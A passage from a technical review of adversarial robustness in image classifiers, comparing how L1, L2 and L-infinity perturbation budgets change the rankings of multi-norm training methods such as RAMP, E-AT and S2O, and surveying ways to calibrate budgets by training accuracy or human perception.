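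The difference is clearest on MNIST. At the small budgets (0.1, 0.3, 1), L1 and L2 attacks raised an ordinary network's error from 0.85% to only 2.3% and 3.1%, respectively. At Tramèr and Boneh's budgets, the same types of attack fooled an ordinary network on about nine in ten images. A study at the small budgets could hardly have found that L-infinity training neglects L1 and L2, since there was almost nothing to defend against in those norms.

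On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the small L1 budget was a real threat, raising the ordinary network's error from 23.3% to 61.0%. L-infinity training lowered the L1 error to 39.6%, while joint training, which included L1 attacks, lowered it only to 47.7%. But the jointly trained network's error was also 8 points higher than the L-infinity-trained network's on unaltered pictures, a larger gap than the 4.6 points between them under the union of attacks. The attacks raised error by about 25 points for the L-infinity-trained network and about 22 for the jointly trained one, so the result looks more like a general loss of accuracy than a conflict between norms.

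### How many perturbations fell inside another ball

Croce and Hein also attacked the ordinary networks in each norm and counted the perturbations that met the budget of another norm.

| Attack | Other ball | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L-infinity | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16.0% |
| L1 | L2 | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 | L-infinity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
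| L2 | L1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity | L1 or L2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% on MNIST follows easily from the budgets. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.3 fits inside an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 if the attacker spreads it evenly over nine pixels. At Tramèr and Boneh's budgets, the attacker would need to spread the perturbation over 45 pixels.

Budgets don't fully determine the count, though. The L2 and L-infinity budgets for the traffic signs are exactly twice those for CIFAR-10, so in both cases a full-length L2 perturbation must change at least 163 coordinates to fit inside the L-infinity ball. The shares were still 0.3% and 16.0%, and that difference must come from the images and the networks. The attack's settings may also matter. The L1 attack on MNIST changed about 1% of the pixels (eight) in each step, while a perturbation that uses the whole L1 budget must change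 at least ten to stay inside the L-infinity ball.

Croce and Hein conclude from the zeros for L1 and L-infinity that robustness in the union is much harder to achieve than robustness in one ball. Their certified results agree with this, but their attack results don't support it consistently. On both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, every L1 perturbation was outside the L-infinity ball, but L-infinity training cut the L1 error by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 3.5 points on the traffic signs. The count describes attacks on a network before robust training and is a poor predictor of the effect of that training.

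### Differences other than the budgets

In Tramèr and Boneh's study, joint training gave union accuracy about 45 points higher than L-infinity training did on both datasets. In Croce and Hein's study, it gave union accuracy 0.2 points lower than L-infinity training on MNIST and 4.6 points lower on CIFAR-10. The direction of this difference is consistent with the geometry, but the studies differed in much more than their radii.

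The networks differed greatly in robustness. Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks of 4/255 on 71.0% of images, while Croce and Hein's withstood attacks of 2/255 on only 47.5%. A small network may also lack the capacity to learn three kinds of robustness at once, which would make joint training look worse for reasons unrelated to the budgets.

Croce and Hein also took their L-infinity-trained networks from an earlier paper and trained the joint ones themselves, so the two kinds of network were not trained under matched conditions. Their joint training on CIFAR-10 used 10 attack steps in every norm. Tramèr and Boneh had found 10 steps too few for a strong L1 attack and used 20.

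Croce and Hein's error rates are also only lower bounds. This matters most on MNIST, because L-infinity training tends to mask gradients there and both of their L1 attacks relied on gradients. The true union error of the L-infinity-trained network could be well above 4.7%, and the certification methods gave no upper bound below 100%. The ordinary network's results are somewhat reassuring, because its training does not encourage gradient masking and the L1 and L2 attacks still succeeded on few pictures.

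Both studies attacked 1,000 test pictures. The MNIST difference between 4.7% and 4.9% is two pictures, which is negligible. The CIFAR-10 difference is 46 pictures, about two standard errors if the two results were independent. The traffic-sign difference is 188 pictures, far more than chance would explain. Results can also vary between training runs. In Croce and Hein's 2022 experiments on MNIST, union accuracy had a standard deviation between runs of 1.3 points for SAT, which picks a norm at random for each batch, and 3.9 points for E-AT, which trains on L1 and L-infinity only.

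On MNIST, the budgets are still the most likely reason why the disadvantage of L-infinity training disappeared, because the L1 and L2 attacks went from nearly harmless to highly damaging against ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the budgets may explain the reversal, but so may the smaller network.

### Changing only the budget

The simplest control is to take a trained network and vary only the test radius. Göpfert and colleagues recommend looking at the whole curve of error against radius, because the curves for two norms can differ in shape as well as scale, and a comparison at one pair of radii hides this. Jiang and colleagues varied the L2 and L-infinity test radii separately for three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained for certified robustness in L-infinity, one in L2 and one in both. They report that the network trained on both norms kept its advantage in certified robustness. But the training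 radius also affects a network's robustness, and this control does not vary it.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026) changes only the kind of adversarial training and its budget, keeping the network, the training settings and the 1,000 training pictures the same. It also measures the size of the perturbations after clipping to valid pixel values, which can be smaller than the nominal budget. The network is tiny, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The attacks take a single step, so the design would need stronger ones to settle how robustness carries over between norms.

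Croce and Hein's 2022 experiment with pairs of L-infinity and L1 training budgets comes closer to answering the question. They started from one network and changed only the radii, but they measured the effect only on L2 robustness, so the results don't show whether joint training becomes more useful as the budgets grow. *RAMP* (2024) changes one CIFAR-10 budget at a time and retrains at each setting. It compares its own method with E-AT, but both train for several norms, so the comparison doesn't show at which budgets L-infinity training alone would have been enough.

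## CIFAR-10 benchmarks with changed budgets

Most papers on training for several norms report results at a single budget triple. *RAMP* reports results at thirteen, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. One is the standard triple of 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, and the other twelve each change one budget. *S2O* adds results at two of the altered triples, (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12). The methods that train on several norms rank in the same order at both as at the standard triple. But a different norm limits union accuracy at each triple, and at (2/255, 0.5, 12) training on L1 alone would probably do about as well as the best of these methods.

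### How RAMP works

RAMP trains on two norms, which the paper calls the key tradeoff pair. The published version picks the two norms whose specialists, networks trained and tested in the same norm, score lowest. At the standard budgets, the specialists score 48.1% in L-infinity, 59.5% in L1 and 68.7% in L2, so the pair is L-infinity and L1. The idea is that a low score indicates a strong attack, and that the convex hull of the two stronger attacks' balls mostly covers the third ball.

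For each training picture, RAMP generates one adversarial example in each norm of the pair, q and r. The first part of its loss, L_max, is the ordinary loss on the more damaging example. The second part compares the network's outputs on the two examples, where each output is a list of probabilities p[j] for the ten classes:

L_KL = average of Σⱼ p_q[j] · log(p_q[j] / p_r[j])

total loss = L_max + λ · L_KL

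The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's outputs on the q and r examples is averaged over only those pictures whose q example the network classifies correctly. The divergence is zero if the two outputs are identical, and reducing it pulls the output on the r example towards the correct output on the q example. This is meant to stop a network that is robust in one norm from losing that robustness while it learns the other. An L-infinity-trained network, for example, loses much of its L-infinity robustness after a single epoch of fine-tuning on L1 attacks.

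When training from scratch, RAMP also uses ordinary training. In each epoch it trains two copies of the network, one on unaltered pictures and one on adversarial examples. If the two updates to a layer's weights point in broadly the same direction, RAMP keeps the ordinary update, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Otherwise it discards the ordinary update for that layer. It then averages what is left with the adversarial update. A RAMP epoch on a ResNet-18 takes 157 seconds, compared with 78 for E-AT, which trains on L1 and L-infinity attacks only, and 219 for MAX, which trains on the most damaging of three attacks.

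### Results at the standard budgets

The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. All the scores except RAMP's come from Croce and Hein's 2022 paper.

| Method | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
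| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 48.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

RAMP's best score of 44.6% is 0.6 points above MAX, a gap of about one standard deviation between runs. With λ = 2, the setting for most of the from-scratch experiments in the published paper, the two methods tie. RAMP reaches its score by giving up L1 accuracy for L-infinity accuracy, which limits union accuracy. It is 5 points lower than E-AT in L1 and 3 points higher in L-infinity.

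RAMP can also fine-tune a network that is already robust in one norm. Its highest union accuracy, 53.3%, comes from a WideResNet-70-16 first trained in L-infinity with extra data. Fine-tuning the same network with E-AT gives 51.6%.

For ResNet-18, a preprint version of *RAMP* reports that fine-tuning raises union accuracy from 38.5% to 43.1%. The first figure must be wrong, because union accuracy cannot exceed L1 accuracy, which the same row of the table gives as 7.7%. The real gain is therefore at least 35 points.

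### The balls at the two altered triples

At (2/255, 0.5, 12), the whole L-infinity ball lies inside the L2 ball, because its corners have an L2 norm of 2/255 × √3,072 = 0.43, which is less than 0.5. The union of the three balls is therefore the union of the L1 and L2 balls, and L-infinity accuracy can't be lower than L2 accuracy. In the published results, L-infinity accuracy is 8 to 9 points higher.

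E-AT scores 64.1% in L2, less than a point below the 64.9% of RAMP, which trains on L2 attacks here. E-AT seems badly suited to this triple, because it trains on the L-infinity ball and leaves out the L2 ball that contains it. Robustness in L1 and L-infinity gives a linear classifier robustness in L2 only up to the hull radius, which is 0.31. L1 training may account for E-AT's L2 score, since the L1 specialists of Croce and Hein also scored 64.9% in L2.

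At (8/255, 1.5, 12), no ball contains another, but the L2 ball comes close to containing the L-infinity ball. Robustness at an L2 radius of 1.5 guarantees L-infinity robustness up to 1.5/√3,072 = 0.0271, or 6.9/255, which is 86% of the L-infinity budget. The L2 ball would need a radius of 1.74 to contain the L-infinity ball.

The perturbations outside the L2 ball are those near the corners of the L-infinity ball, and strong attacks use them. Araujo and colleagues measured the L2 norms of L-infinity attacks at almost the same budget. The typical attack on an ordinary network would fit inside an L2 ball of radius 1.5, but the typical attack on an L2-trained network had an L2 norm of 1.64 and would fall outside it.

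The L2 budget is also almost two and a half times the hull radius of 0.61, and here E-AT does fail. Its L2 accuracy is 25.5%, compared with 35.7% for MAX and 37.2% for RAMP, which both train on L2 attacks.

At this triple, RAMP trains on L2 and L-infinity but not on L1. Its L1 accuracy is still 51.1%, higher than the 48.3% it reaches at the standard budgets, where it does train on L1. This is possibly because the larger L2 ball contains many more of the perturbations available to the L1 attacker. An L1 perturbation of size 12, spread equally over m coordinates, fits inside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 only if m is at least 576, but it fits inside one of radius 1.5 if m is at least 64.

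### Does the pair consist of the two largest balls?

The published *RAMP* paper attributes the strength of the two chosen attacks partly to their "larger and most distinct search areas". A preprint version describes the selection rule as picking the two balls with the largest volumes, but its appendix contains no volume calculation.

We can check this with the exact volume formulas. The table converts each ball to the L-infinity ball of equal volume and gives that ball's radius in brightness steps out of 255.

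| Budget triple | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Two largest balls | RAMP's pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8/255, 0.5, 12) | 8 | 4.7 | 2.7 | L-infinity and L2 | L-infinity and L1 |
| (2/255, 0.5, 12) | 2 | 4.7 | 2.7 | L2 and L1 | L1 and L2 |
| (8/255, 1.5, 12) | 8 | 14.2 | 2.7 | L2 and L-infinity | L2 and L-infinity |

The volume rule gives the same pair as RAMP for the two altered budget triples but not for the standard one, where the L1 ball is the smallest. The L1 budget would have to exceed 21 for the L1 ball to be larger than the L2 ball. RAMP chooses L-infinity and L1 for every L1 budget from 6 to 15, so volume can't determine its choice. The specialists' accuracy gives the right pair in all three cases.

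The mismatch is unsurprising, because volume is a poor guide to the strength of L1 attacks. If RAMP's training norms had been chosen by volume at the standard budgets, they would have been L-infinity and L2, but not L1. That would probably have lowered union accuracy, since neither L-infinity nor L2 training alone gives much robustness in L1.

### Changing one budget at a time

The published paper compares RAMP with E-AT at all twelve altered triples. The table gives union accuracy for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. At each triple, both methods scored lowest in the same norm, which the table also lists.

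| Budget changed | E-AT | RAMP | Hardest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 44.0% | L-infinity |
| L-infinity to 2/255 | 55.4% | 59.1% | L1 |
| L-infinity to 4/255 | 53.7% | 57.4% | L1 |
| L-infinity to 12/255 | 28.7% | 33.3% | L-infinity |
| L-infinity to 16/255 | 18.7% | 25.0% | L-infinity |
| L2 to 0.25 | 40.5% | 44.5% | L-infinity |
| L2 to 0.75 | 40.5% | 44.5% | L-infinity |
| L2 to 1.0 | 40.3% | 44.1% | L-infinity |
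| L2 to 1.5 | 25.5% | 37.1% | L2 |
| L1 to 6 | 42.8% | 46.0% | L-infinity |
| L1 to 9 | 41.4% | 45.9% | L-infinity |
| L1 to 15 | 39.2% | 43.3% | L-infinity |
| L1 to 18 | 38.0% | 41.9% | L-infinity |

Union accuracy depends far more on the L-infinity budget than on the L1 budget. Tripling the L1 budget from 6 to 18 lowers either method's union accuracy by less than 5 points, while tripling the L-infinity budget from 4/255 to 12/255 lowers it by about 25. At the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, L-infinity attacks already make the networks misclassify more pictures than L1 attacks do, so a stronger L1 attack mostly succeeds on pictures that were already misclassified.

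E-AT never trains on L2 attacks, so its training is the same in every L2 row and only the test radius changes. Its L2 accuracy falls from 75.6% at a radius of 0.25 to 57.6% at 0.75, 47.3% at 1.0 and 25.5% at 1.5. Union accuracy hardly changes until L2 accuracy drops below L-infinity accuracy, which is about 41%. Interpolating between the last two radii puts that point at an L2 radius of about 1.14, nearly twice the hull radius of 0.61. An L2 budget outside the hull therefore doesn't have to lower union accuracy, because attacks in another norm may still be harder to resist.

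RAMP beats E-AT at every altered triple, by 3 to 6 points at eleven of them and by 11.6 at an L2 budget of 1.5. Some of that lead probably comes from how E-AT was rerun. The new E-AT networks scored 40.5% in the union at L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.75, so they would have scored about the same at any budget in between. At 0.5, Croce and Hein's E-AT networks averaged 42.4%. About two points of RAMP's lead at the altered budgets may therefore reflect a weaker version of E-AT.

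The gap is similar for a larger network. Croce and Hein reported a union accuracy of 46.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with E-AT and the TRADES loss at the standard budgets. In a preprint version of *RAMP*, the rerun of this method scored 44.0%, and RAMP with the same loss scored 45.8%. RAMP therefore ranks above E-AT if we use the rerun and below it if we use the original result, even though the budgets are identical.

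### S2O on top of RAMP

*S2O* proposes a penalty that can be added to other adversarial training methods. The paper treats a network's weights as random variables and derives a bound on the error under attack that becomes tighter when the weights are less correlated. Measuring those correlations directly would take a lot of computation, so the penalty uses correlations between the outputs of units in the last layer. The multi-norm experiment adds this penalty to RAMP.

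| Budget triple | Method | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2/255, 0.5, 12) | E-AT | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| (2/255, 0.5, 12) | MAX | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| (2/255, 0.5, 12) | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| (2/255, 0.5, 12) | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| (8/255, 1.5, 12) | E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
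| (8/255, 1.5, 12) | MAX | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| (8/255, 1.5, 12) | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| (8/255, 1.5, 12) | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

The penalty raises union accuracy by 0.8 points at the first triple and 0.4 at the second. These gains are hard to distinguish from chance, because the table doesn't include variation between runs. RAMP's union accuracy at the standard budgets has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points. The scores for the other three methods match the published RAMP results exactly, so they add no independent evidence about the ranking. A preprint version of RAMP with λ = 5 had already reached 59.7% and 37.3%, only 0.2 points below S2O at both triples.

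The multi-norm comparison leaves out the standard triple, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would also help where L-infinity is the hardest norm.

### Does the ranking change?

| | (8/255, 0.5, 12) | (2/255, 0.5, 12) | (8/255, 1.5, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | None | L-infinity ball inside L2 ball | None |
| Hull radius | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| L2 budget within the hull radius | Yes | No | No |
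| Hardest norm | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
| Union ranking | RAMP, MAX, E-AT | RAMP, MAX, E-AT | RAMP, MAX, E-AT |
| RAMP's lead over MAX | 0 to 0.6 points | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| MAX's lead over E-AT | 1.6 points | 1.0 point | 10.1 points |

Each of the three norms is the hardest at one of the triples, but the methods keep the same order by union accuracy. S2O would come first at the two triples where it was tested. RAMP's lead over MAX isn't secure, though, since it is only 0.1 points at (2/255, 0.5, 12) and 0.3 at (8/255, 1.5, 12) when both methods fine-tune an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 instead of starting from scratch. The comparison at the altered triples also leaves out SAT, AVG and MSD, so their positions could change.

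Rankings within a single norm are less stable. The L1 budget is 12 in all three triples. At the standard triple, E-AT has the best L1 accuracy of the three methods, 53.6%, and RAMP is about 5 points behind. With the L-infinity budget at 2/255, RAMP leads with 59.1% and E-AT is last with 55.4%. Which method is better in L1 therefore depends on the L-infinity budget used in training, even if the L1 attack is the same.

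The choice of triple also affects accuracy on unaltered pictures. At an L2 budget of 1.5, RAMP's union accuracy is 11.6 points higher than E-AT's, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 9.1 points lower. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether an L2 perturbation of 1.5 is a realistic threat, and *RAMP* does not argue that it is. The two triples show what happens when the key pair changes.

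### When L1 training is enough

The tables for the altered triples contain only methods that train on several norms. Adding networks trained on L1 alone changes the comparison. At the standard budgets, Croce and Hein's L1-trained networks have a union accuracy of 22.1%, half that of RAMP, because they withstand L-infinity attacks on only 22.1% of images. At (2/255, 0.5, 12), L-infinity attacks no longer limit their union accuracy. Their L2 accuracy is 64.9%, and their L-infinity accuracy must be at least as high because the L-infinity ball of radius 2/255 lies inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5.

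The L1 specialists' union accuracy at this triple then depends only on L1 and L2. It is at most their L1 accuracy of 59.5%, and probably close to it. For all four joint methods in the S2O table, union accuracy equals L1 accuracy, so nearly every picture that withstands the L1 attack also withstands the L2 attack. If the same holds for the specialists, they would roughly match RAMP at 59.1% and beat MAX at 56.4% and E-AT at 55.4%. Changing one budget would then move simple L1 training from far below the joint methods to level with the best of them.

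The conflict between norms shrinks in the same way. Without a tradeoff, union accuracy could reach the weakest specialist's score. At an L-infinity budget of 2/255 or 4/255, that is very likely the L1 specialist's 59.5%, and at 8/255 it is the L-infinity specialist's 48.1%. RAMP with λ = 2 falls short of these scores by 0.4 points at 2/255, 2.1 at 4/255 and 4.1 at 8/255. The specialists and the RAMP networks come from different research groups, so a difference of a point or two may not mean much, but the shortfall grows with the L-infinity budget.

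Reducing the L-infinity budget makes L1 training sufficient, but it doesn't make a network trained only on L-infinity more robust to L1 attacks. A network trained at 8/255 has 6.3% accuracy against an L1 attack of 12, so its union accuracy can't exceed 6.3% at any of the three triples.

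## Setting budgets by measured difficulty, or reporting all of them

At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, L1 training performs far worse than the joint methods, but lowering the L-infinity budget probably closes the gap. Because the result depends so much on that budget, the choice needs a better basis than convention. Some researchers set budgets by a measurement, such as the accuracy that training can reach against an attack or the point at which people notice a change. Others report accuracy at every radius instead of choosing one.

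### Testing a range of sizes

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained and attacked ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. They used 32 attacks of five types: L-infinity, L2, L1, elastic and JPEG. Elastic attacks warp the picture, and JPEG attacks alter the frequency coefficients used in JPEG compression. Each type had six or seven sizes, each twice the one before. They ran from 1/255 to 32/255 in L-infinity, from 0.59 to 18.8 in L2 and from 37.5 to 2,400 in L1.

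Kang and colleagues used two rules to set the ends of each range. At the smallest size, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered pictures. At the largest, the attack should either reduce accuracy substantially despite the training or change the picture enough to confuse people. To illustrate the risk of a poor choice, they cut the ranges unevenly, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they do over the full ranges.

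Even good ranges don't determine which L2 size corresponds to which L-infinity size, so the researchers drew only conclusions that hold however the sizes are matched. For example, training against elastic attacks of size 4 or larger generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes and lowered it against all other types. Rescaling the other attacks would not remove that conflict.

They also concluded that L2 training is slightly better than L-infinity training, because it gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against everything else. But the way they paired L2 and L-infinity sizes favours L2 training. Robustness at each L2 size guarantees robustness up to 77% of the paired L-infinity size, compared with 33% at the usual ImageNet budgets of 2 for L2 and 4/255 for L-infinity. One of their comparisons doesn't depend on the pairing, however.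 Against each attack in the stronger half, the network trained at the largest L2 size did at least as well as whichever L-infinity-trained network did best against that attack.

### Matching attacks by the accuracy that training can reach

The group's follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), turns the difficulty of an attack into a number. The adversarial training accuracy, or ATA, of an attack at a given size is the best accuracy that any network trained against that attack reaches at that size. The procedure has four steps:

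1. Find the smallest useful size, the largest one at which training still keeps accuracy close to that on unaltered pictures (within 3 points of 87% on the ImageNet subset).
2. Find the largest useful size, at which accuracy falls below 25% despite training or the pictures confuse people. For CIFAR-10, the threshold was 40%.
3. Train networks at sizes that double from the smallest to the largest, and record the ATA at each size. The best network for a given test size may have trained at a larger one.
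4. For each attack, keep the six sizes whose ATA values are closest to those of six L-infinity sizes.

The table gives the result for CIFAR-10, with sizes converted to the scale from 0 to 1.

| L-infinity size | ATA | L2 size | ATA | L1 size | ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 0.16 | 90.1% | 0.76 | 92.2% |
| 2/255 | 87.8% | 0.31 | 86.4% | 1.5 | 90.0% |
| 4/255 | 81.6% | 0.63 | 79.6% | 3.1 | 83.2% |
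| 8/255 | 71.3% | 1.25 | 67.3% | 6.1 | 73.8% |
| 16/255 | 46.5% | 2.5 | 49.9% | 24.5 | 47.4% |
| 32/255 | 23.1% | 10.0 | 17.3% | 97.9 | 35.3% |

A network's UAR score against an attack is the sum of its accuracies at the six sizes divided by the sum of the six ATA values, times 100. Suppose a network's accuracies at the six L1 sizes are 80%, 75%, 60%, 40%, 10% and 0%. They add up to 265 and the L1 ATA values add up to 421.9, so its UAR is about 63. Small sizes contribute more to the score because accuracies are higher there. In L-infinity, the three smallest sizes make up 65% of the ATA sum.

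Interpolating between the sizes in the table gives budgets of about 1.0 in L2 and 7 in L1 that match the difficulty of 8/255 in L-infinity. The usual budgets are 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. Switching to the matched budgets reduces the hull radius from 0.61 to 0.47. The new L2 budget is more than twice that radius, so the argument for leaving L2 attacks out of training no longer applies.

The smaller L1 budget would make L-infinity-trained networks look less weak in L1, but probably not strong. Croce and Hein tested two such networks at an L1 budget of 8, and the networks scored only 21% and 30%.

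### What the difficulty scale depends on

ATA depends on the attack and the training method as well as the norm. Kang and colleagues used targeted attacks, which push each picture towards one randomly chosen wrong class and so succeed less often than attacks that accept any wrong class. At 8/255 in L-infinity, their best network kept 71.3% accuracy, while Croce and Hein's L-infinity specialists averaged 48.1% under AutoAttack.

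The two measurements also rank the norms differently. By interpolation, the ATA values at the standard budgets are about 71% in L-infinity, 82% in L2 and 61% in L1, so L1 is the hardest norm. Croce and Hein's specialists reach 48.1%, 68.7% and 59.5%, which makes L-infinity the hardest. Matching the difficulty of the L-infinity budget of 8/255 would require a larger L2 budget by either measurement, but a smaller L1 budget by the first and a larger one by the second.

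Weak L1 attacks may explain part of the disagreement. The follow-up's L1 attack accounted for the limits on pixel values, but 35.3% accuracy at an L1 budget of 98 still seems high when Croce and Hein's specialists scored about 60% at 12. The group also had difficulty training on CIFAR-10 at larger L1 and L2 budgets. If training fails in one norm because the method is poor, ATA falls and the calibrated budget shrinks, which makes that norm look easier in later comparisons.

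UAR is still useful for detecting conflicts because it covers a range of radii in each norm. The table gives scores on the ImageNet subset. The last column averages UAR over L1, elastic, JPEG and three attacks that simulate fog, snow and textured noise.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | Average UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
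| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the L-infinity training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 adds 17 points to the L-infinity score and lowers the L2 score by almost 14. A single unlucky choice of test radius can't have caused this drop, but lower accuracy on unaltered images accounts for part of it. Raising the L2 training budget from 2.4 to 9.4 improves both scores, so in these results only raising the L-infinity budget improves one score while lowering the other.

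An earlier version of the follow-up also trained on L-infinity and L1 attacks jointly, using whichever was more damaging for each update. At small budgets, this gave accuracies slightly below those of single-norm training. At budgets of 16/255 in L-infinity and 2,400 in L1, two joint runs reached 16% to 22% in L-infinity and 16% to 24% in L1 on new pictures, while single-norm training reached 63% and 59%. The joint networks still scored 86% to 88% on the training pictures, so the problem was overfitting, as Tramèr and Boneh had suspected for their smaller shortfall on CIFAR-10. The same pair of norms can therefore look compatible or incompatible depending on the budgets.

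### A fixed drop in accuracy

Duhme and colleagues set budgets without training a network for every attack. For each network and dataset, they measure accuracy on unaltered test pictures, then choose the radius in each norm at which an attack cuts that accuracy to a third. If a network classifies 90% of unaltered pictures correctly, its L1 and L2 budgets are the radii at which attacks reduce its accuracy to 30%.

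They used these budgets to study the shape of perturbations for p from 1 to 2. Perturbations combined sparsity and smoothness best at p between 1.3 and 1.5, rather than at L1 or L2. Part of the pattern near p = 1 is an artifact of the attacks, because they used one algorithm at exactly 1 and another from 1.01 upwards.

The rule suits that purpose, since it makes all the attacks equally effective before their shapes are compared. It can't be used to compare how robust networks are, because every network ends up with a third of its original accuracy, and a more robust network gets a larger budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, report the accuracy of several CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks at five L-infinity radii, which is enough to estimate the budget each would get.

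| Training budget | Unaltered pictures | Target accuracy | Resulting L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 31.7% | 1.5/255 |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 31.0% | 6.6/255 |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 30.4% | 7.8/255 |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 28.0% | Above 8/255 |

The rule would also hide differences between norms. Croce and Hein's L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 scored 83.7% on unaltered pictures, so its target would be 27.9%. It scored 7.7% in L1 at a budget of 12 and 59.8% in L2 at a budget of 0.5. The rule would lower the L1 budget and raise the L2 budget until both accuracies were 27.9%, and the results would no longer show the model's weakness in L1.

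### What people notice

Perturbations were originally limited so that an attacked picture would still look the same to a person. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which attacked images within pixel norms. Half of the 27 used norms because earlier papers had, and one fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

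They then tested the assumption with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 268,203 coordinates. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until they could just see a difference from the original. The analysis kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks. The median sizes of just-noticeable changes to the same picture differed widely, whereas all such changes would have the same size in a particular norm if people judged changes by that norm.

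| Norm | Picture | One perturbation | Another perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 4,190 (single-step attack) | 35 (96 random pixels) |
| L2 | Macaw | 17.3 (every coordinate changed equally) | 4.1 (projected gradient descent) |
| L-infinity | Cat | 35/255 (8 × 12 rectangle) | 12/255 (101 × 101 rectangle) |

The ImageNet L1 budget of 255 is equivalent to about 454 at this picture size. That is 13 times the amount at which people noticed the changed pixels on the panda but a ninth of the amount at which they noticed the single-step attack, so no single L1 budget could match perception for both.

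One change in the L2 row darkened every bright coordinate and brightened every dark one. People noticed it on the macaw at 8.5 brightness steps per coordinate, but they noticed the adversarial pattern at a root-mean-square change of only about 2 steps.

Another comparison rules out every Lp norm as a measure of what people notice. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values on the cat picture by the same amount, a, either at random positions or around the eyes. The Lp norm is a · 288^(1/p) in both cases, so if it determined what people notice, they would notice both changes at the same a. The median a at which they noticed was 62 brightness steps at random positions and 37 around the eyes. Sen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Sharif and colleagues, in which people could label two small pictures differently even though both were the same L0, L2 or L-infinity distance from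 the original.

Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the L3 norm came closest to the human data, but it didn't fit the data well either. The study covers only three photographs, and participants could always go back to the original, which someone inspecting pictures in practice may not have. It also measures when a change becomes visible, which happens well before a cat in the picture becomes unrecognizable.

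Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ran a larger comparison on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested seven types of perturbation, including L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring, and measured how noticeable each was at several sizes. With such data, researchers can choose the size of each attack so that all are equally noticeable.

Asking people about every perturbation during training would be impractical, so they used a distance called LPIPS as a substitute. It feeds both pictures through a neural network, normalises the values inside the network and takes the Euclidean distance between the two sets of values. They reported that LPIPS correlates well with people's judgements across the attack types, and trained networks against attacks limited by it. On 100 ImageNet classes, this training gave 32.5% accuracy against the union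 of L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks. L2 training gave 12.3% and L-infinity training 0.5%, even though each used one of the five attacks.

The substitute has its own problems. Sen and colleagues tested a distance based on a deep network's internal values and rejected it as a match for human perception. Their test requires all just-noticeable changes to have equal size, and a measure can fail it even if it correlates well with human judgements. The result also depends on the kind of attack. An attack limited by LPIPS reduced the accuracy of the most robust network in Laidlaw and colleagues' study to 2.4%.

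### Robustness curves

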